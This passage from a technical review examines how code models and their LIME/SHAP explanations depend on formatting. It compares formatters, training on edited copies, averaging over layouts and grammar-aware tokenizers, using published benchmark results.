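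Bastings and colleagues planted only words, but the approach can be adapted to layout in a vulnerability dataset:

1. Strip the trailing whitespace from every line in the dataset, so that none of the original examples contains the cue.
2. Copy some of the functions. In each copy, add a tab to the end of one random line and label it "vulnerable", or add two spaces and label it "safe".
3. Train one detector on the mixed data and one on the stripped originals.
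4. Test both on new functions that all contain a cue. The first should be right nearly every time and the second about half the time.
5. Explain the first detector's predictions and record the rank of the planted whitespace.

The tokenizer and the loading script must both preserve trailing whitespace, or the detector can't learn the cue. LIME with its default word features will fail this test whatever its other settings, because the planted whitespace isn't one of its features.

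A cue that is spread over the whole file is harder to find. If a detector recognizes tab indentation and any one of a function's 12 tabs is enough, hiding a single tab changes nothing because the other 11 remain. LIME gives most weight to copies with little missing, so it may score every tab near zero and leave them all out of the top ten, even though they determine the prediction. SHAP would give each tab a twelfth of the effect. Tabs would then fill the top ten if nothing else affected the prediction, but in a detector that also uses names or calls, each tab could rank below those. Treating all the indentation as one feature solves both problems, and planting both kinds of cue would show whether an explainer needs this grouping.

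Attribution methods also struggle with cues that consist of something missing. In another test from the GPT-2 study, which used pairs of sentences that differed in one known respect, the methods detected inserted sentiment fairly well (AUROC 0.792) but were close to guessing on deletions (0.520). A detector of AI-written code might similarly treat the absence of stray spaces as a sign of AI, and an explainer that scores only the tokens in the file cannot highlight missing spaces.

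A planted cue tests only the explainer, so success doesn't show that the detector people actually use relies on layout. The explainer may also find a planted cue that predicts the label perfectly but miss a weaker one that the real detector combines with names and comments. If the explainer gives indentation a high score for the real detector, the direct check is to reindent those functions and see whether the predicted probability changes.

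## Ways to reduce dependence on formatting

If a test shows that a model depends on layout, developers can reformat its input, train it differently, combine its predictions for several layouts, or replace its tokenizer.

| Method | Do two layouts always get the same prediction? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One formatter for every input | Yes, if the formatter produces the same text from both | The code has to parse |
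| Training on edited copies | No | Retraining |
| Averaging over several layouts | Only if every input goes through the same set of layouts | One model run per layout |
| Grammar-aware tokenizer | Only if it discards optional layout | Retraining, and often a parser |

The experiments on these methods measured predictions, so the methods' effects on LIME and SHAP have to be inferred from how the two explainers work.

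### One formatter for every input

If a formatter `N` processes each program `x` before the model `f` does, the prediction becomes `f(N(x))`. Two versions of a program then get the same prediction whenever `N` turns them into the same text, apart from any randomness in the model. One can check whether the formatted texts match without running the model.

The guarantee covers only edits that the formatter undoes. Black resets indentation width and the spacing around most operators, but it keeps a single blank line between two statements in a function, so adding one still changes the model's input.

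The formatter also leaves the model unchanged. In the earlier example of a detector that has learned "tabs mean vulnerable", a formatter that uses spaces would make it label every function safe, so its predictions would be consistent but useless. Retraining on formatted code removes that cue, but the new model may still react to other layouts if someone runs it without the formatter.

Many formatters can't process code that doesn't parse, such as a file with a syntax error or a fragment of a patch. Black, for example, reports an error on a Python prompt that stops after `for x in xs:`. The pipeline must then reject the prompt or pass it on unformatted, without the guarantee. This makes the method better suited to classifying whole files than to autocomplete.

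Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, worked out when such a pipeline costs accuracy. They put all programs that the edits can turn into one another in the same group. A classifier that ignores the edits must give the whole group one label, so its best possible accuracy is

```
sum over groups C of   max over labels l of   P(program is in C and has label l)
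```

For example, if one author submits a short program six times with tabs and another submits the same program four times with spaces, a classifier that uses layout to identify the author can get all ten right. After formatting, the ten copies are identical, so it can get at most six right. In vulnerability detection, every layout of a function has the same correct label, so the formula gives a loss of zero. If a detector's test score falls after retraining on formatted code, the lost points may well have come from a shortcut.

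Their own normalizer changed syntax instead of layout, for instance by turning `for` loops into `while` loops. It undid 35 of the 42 kinds of rewrite used by an automated attack on authorship classifiers. They tested it on 1,632 C++ files by 204 authors. These are the accuracies for a recurrent neural network:

| Test files | Ordinary training | Training on attacked files | Training on normalized files |
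|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Attacked with the 35 rewrites that the normalizer undoes | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| Attacked with all 42 rewrites | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
| Attacked with the other seven | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

Normalization lowered accuracy on unaltered files by almost ten points and protected much less against rewrites that it did not undo. Even the 35 rewrites it was built to undo lowered accuracy by five points, because the normalizer is a fast approximation that does not always turn two versions of a file into the same text. Normalizing the data took less than 12 hours, while training on attacked files took more than 20 days. The attack searches for rewrites that fool the classifier, so ordinary reformatting should lower accuracy far less.

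*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), which introduced the attack, also tested a real formatter, clang-format. A classifier that used only layout features identified 27.5% of the programmers, but only 4.5% after clang-format was run on the test files. Random guessing among the 204 authors would identify about 0.5%, so some layout clues seem to have survived formatting. A classifier retrained on formatted files might find more of these clues.

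For LIME and SHAP, the formatter should run before the explainer hides any tokens. If two versions of the code become the same text, they have the same features and the same possible masked copies, so their scores can differ only because of random sampling. A fixed random seed removes that difference. If the explainer hides tokens first, the formatter will fail on many of the masked copies. Hiding a long argument could also let the formatter join two lines, so the argument's score would include the effect of a layout change.

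However, a fixed layout doesn't repair the damage from masking or show that the scores are correct. In the example where tabs doubled the effect of a risky call, the call would score 0.4 every time if a formatter replaced tabs with spaces, and the scores wouldn't reveal that the model responds to tabs.

### Training on edited copies

Training on edited copies changes the model itself, so it can also help with half-written code that a formatter rejects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, did this with three CodeGen models, using the edits from the ReCode benchmark. They applied at most two random edits to each file they altered, and kept the original in the training data alongside the edited copy. Training minimized a sum of errors, of which three matter for layout:

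```
  error in predicting the original code
+ error in predicting the edited copy, except for unnatural inserted tokens
+ difference between the predictions for the two versions at unchanged tokens
```

The exception in the second line lets the model learn to handle typos and dead code without learning to write them. The third line uses the KL divergence, which is zero when the model assigns the same next-token probabilities in both versions. A fourth term covers variable and function names.

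Zhang and colleagues also distinguish edits that leave the correct continuation unchanged from edits that require it to change too. By their definition, adding a blank line leaves it unchanged. Switching a Python prompt from spaces to tabs changes the correct continuation if the model has to continue inside a block, because the new lines must also use tabs.

The table gives ReCode's format scores, the percentage of problems solved in the worst case over ten edited versions:

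| Model | Before training | Further training on unedited code | Some files replaced by edited copies | CodeFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 9.54 | 15.96 | 18.58 | 21.58 |
| CodeGen-2B | 24.45 | 32.00 | 34.50 | 34.36 |
| CodeGen-6B | 25.47 | 35.80 | 42.18 | 44.87 |

More than half of the largest model's 19.4-point gain came from training on more code, so CodeFort should be compared with the second column. Its advantage over that column is 5.6, 2.4 and 9.1 points. For the 2B model, CodeFort did no better than the simpler method of replacing some files with edited copies.

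CodeFort training had little effect on accuracy with unedited prompts. The 6B model solved 53.2% of the problems after CodeFort training, compared with 54.9% after further training on unedited code. The smallest model improved from 29.2% to 31.0%.

These gains are not purely about layout, because the format score includes the conversion of docstrings to comments, and the training data also contained renamed variables and altered syntax. Zhang and colleagues generated five answers per prompt, which implies some random sampling. A model that simply answers more consistently would therefore also get a better worst-case score. The gains may not carry over to current models.

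The test edits were the same kinds as the training edits, which is a concern because Risse and Böhme found that training on edited code did not help vulnerability detectors handle other kinds of edits. On the Devign data, edits to the test set lowered the accuracy of their six detectors by an average of 2.5 points. Training on a different edit increased the drop to 3.2 points. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered some of the lost accuracy, possibly because several of the edits are similar, such as those that add comments. It therefore makes sense to train on many layouts and reserve a few for the final test.

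Inserting whitespace alone lowered these detectors' accuracy by less than one point on average, so there was little accuracy to recover. However, some predictions may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, cancelling out in the average.

If training makes a model less dependent on layout, its LIME and SHAP scores should vary less between layouts. But they can still differ, because the tokenizer may split a name differently and the explainer hides parts of the code. CodeFort's third term compares predictions for complete code, so it doesn't require the model's predictions to change in the same way when `n` is deleted from `f(n)` and from `f( n )`. Robin also trains on edited copies, but it trains the explainer, not the model.

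A formatter can be combined with training. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues propose using a program to normalize the edits it can undo, and training the model on the rest. For layout, this could mean running the formatter Black on every file and then training on copies with blank lines in different places.

### Averaging over several layouts

A model can also classify several versions of a program and combine the results. An early method for code, from *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021), averages the predictions for three edited copies and adds the prediction for the original. The original therefore counts as much as the three copies together, so its layout still affects the result.

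A detector might give a function probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in three styles, which average 0.6. If the prediction for the original file counts for half and this average for the other half, the result is 0.75 when the file arrives in the first style and 0.5 when it arrives in the third. If the tool instead always converts the file to the same three styles and ignores the original layout, the result is always 0.6. This approach is in effect a formatter with three target styles, so it has the same problem with code that does not parse.

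Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tested whether combining predictions makes vulnerability detectors more accurate. They checked up to 20 altered functions for each of 39 edits from four earlier publications and found that 23 of the edits changed what the code did. Of the remaining 16, two are layout edits, one that inserts whitespace and one that removes line breaks and tabs. A check of 20 functions could miss a rare case in which removing a line break changes the program.

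They applied the edits to the 2,732 test functions of the Devign dataset and combined the predictions by majority vote, averaging, or learned weights. None of the combinations beat the better detector used alone.

| Method | VulBERTa | PLBART |
|---|---|---|
| Original function only | 64.71% | 61.79% |
| Majority vote with edited copies (best version) | 51.43% | 48.13% |
| Average with edited copies | 52.49% | 50.84% |
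| Learned weights (best version) | 52.34% | 59.19% |

Labelling every function safe would score about 54%, more than VulBERTa reached with any of these combinations. Averaging the two detectors' predictions for the unedited code gave 62.52%, the best result of any combination.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Risse and Böhme, who trained the same two types of detector on the same dataset and published the code that Hort and colleagues used for both layout edits. In Risse and Böhme's experiments, edits lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points for VulBERTa and 2.1 for PLBART. If a detector classifies the edited copies nearly as well as the originals, including them should not lower the combined accuracy to around 50%. Hort and colleagues also report that 49% of the labels changed after an edit, which is about what we would expect from two unrelated sets of labels. An error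 that matched predictions with the wrong functions could explain this, but that is only a guess.

The study is therefore weak evidence against averaging. The combinations also pooled all 16 edits, so they don't show whether averaging over layouts alone would help.

Averaging has a simple effect on SHAP. If the features are lexical tokens and the explainer hides each token in every layout at once, the exact Shapley values satisfy

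```
φ(i) for the averaged prediction = average of φ(i) over the layouts
```

In the risky call example, the call is the only feature and scores 0.8 with tabs and 0.4 with spaces, so its score in the averaged model is 0.6. That score is correct for the combined prediction but hides the difference between layouts, so the separate scores are worth keeping. LIME's scores average in the same way if every layout uses the same random copies, weights and selected features. Explaining the averaged model also takes longer, since 1,500 masked copies in three layouts require 4,500 model runs. Masking still causes damage in each layout, which affects the average.

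### Tokenizers that follow the grammar

Li and colleagues released their TokDrift tests partly to encourage work on grammar-aware tokenizers. One recent proposal, *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), keeps a model's vocabulary and changes only how the tokenizer divides the text. It estimates a probability for every token, separately for each language, and the tokenizer chooses the division whose token probabilities have the highest product. If `):` has a probability of 0.001 in Python, while `)` has 0.04 and `:` has 0.03, the tokenizer splits `):` into two tokens, because 0.04 × 0.03 is 0.0012, which is higher than 0.001. The tokenizer tries every language's probabilities and uses the best result, so it works without being told which language the code is in.

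The new divisions matched the boundaries in the syntax tree better in all nine programming languages and with every tokenizer that Meister and colleagues tried. They have not yet tested the divisions in training models for code, so whether this helps such models is unknown. When they trained two small models on human languages, only one of nine differences in a grammar test was statistically significant.

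Better boundaries also don't make a model insensitive to layout. In the earlier `.factorial` example, such a tokenizer might produce `.` and `factorial`, but after an added space it could still produce `.` and `␣factorial`, which has a different ID from `factorial`.

*Grammar-Based Code Representation* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the program text with grammar rules. A parser builds the syntax tree, and the model receives it as a sequence of rules such as `parameters → identifier`, with ordinary subword tokens for names and strings. Since formatting edits don't change the tree, two layouts of the same complete program should give the same sequence.

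They trained two small models further on about 10 billion tokens of Python, once in this form and once as ordinary text:

| Base model | Benchmark | Ordinary tokens | Grammar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 43.9% | 63.4% |
| | MBPP | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HumanEval | 50.6% | 63.4% |
| | MBPP | 60.3% | 64.8% |

The models trained on ordinary tokens already made almost no syntax errors, so avoiding them cannot explain the gains. Liang and colleagues suggest that grammar rules make small but important differences between programs easier to notice. The scores measure accuracy on standard prompts, not flip rates. A tool built this way needs a parser that can handle unfinished code. It also has to choose a layout when it turns the model's output back into text, so an autocomplete tool would need a separate step to match the formatting of the user's file.

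For attributions, LangMAP would reduce the number of tokens that span two parts of the code, such as `(n`, making it easier to add up scores for each lexical token. Whitespace could still receive scores, and a formatting edit could still change how many pieces a name is split into. With grammar rules, both layouts have the same features, but hiding a rule from the model is harder. Deleting one can leave a sequence that no longer describes a tree, which would never have appeared in training. An explainer could instead substitute another rule that fits in the same place, but the score would then measure the effect of replacing the original construct rather than removing it.
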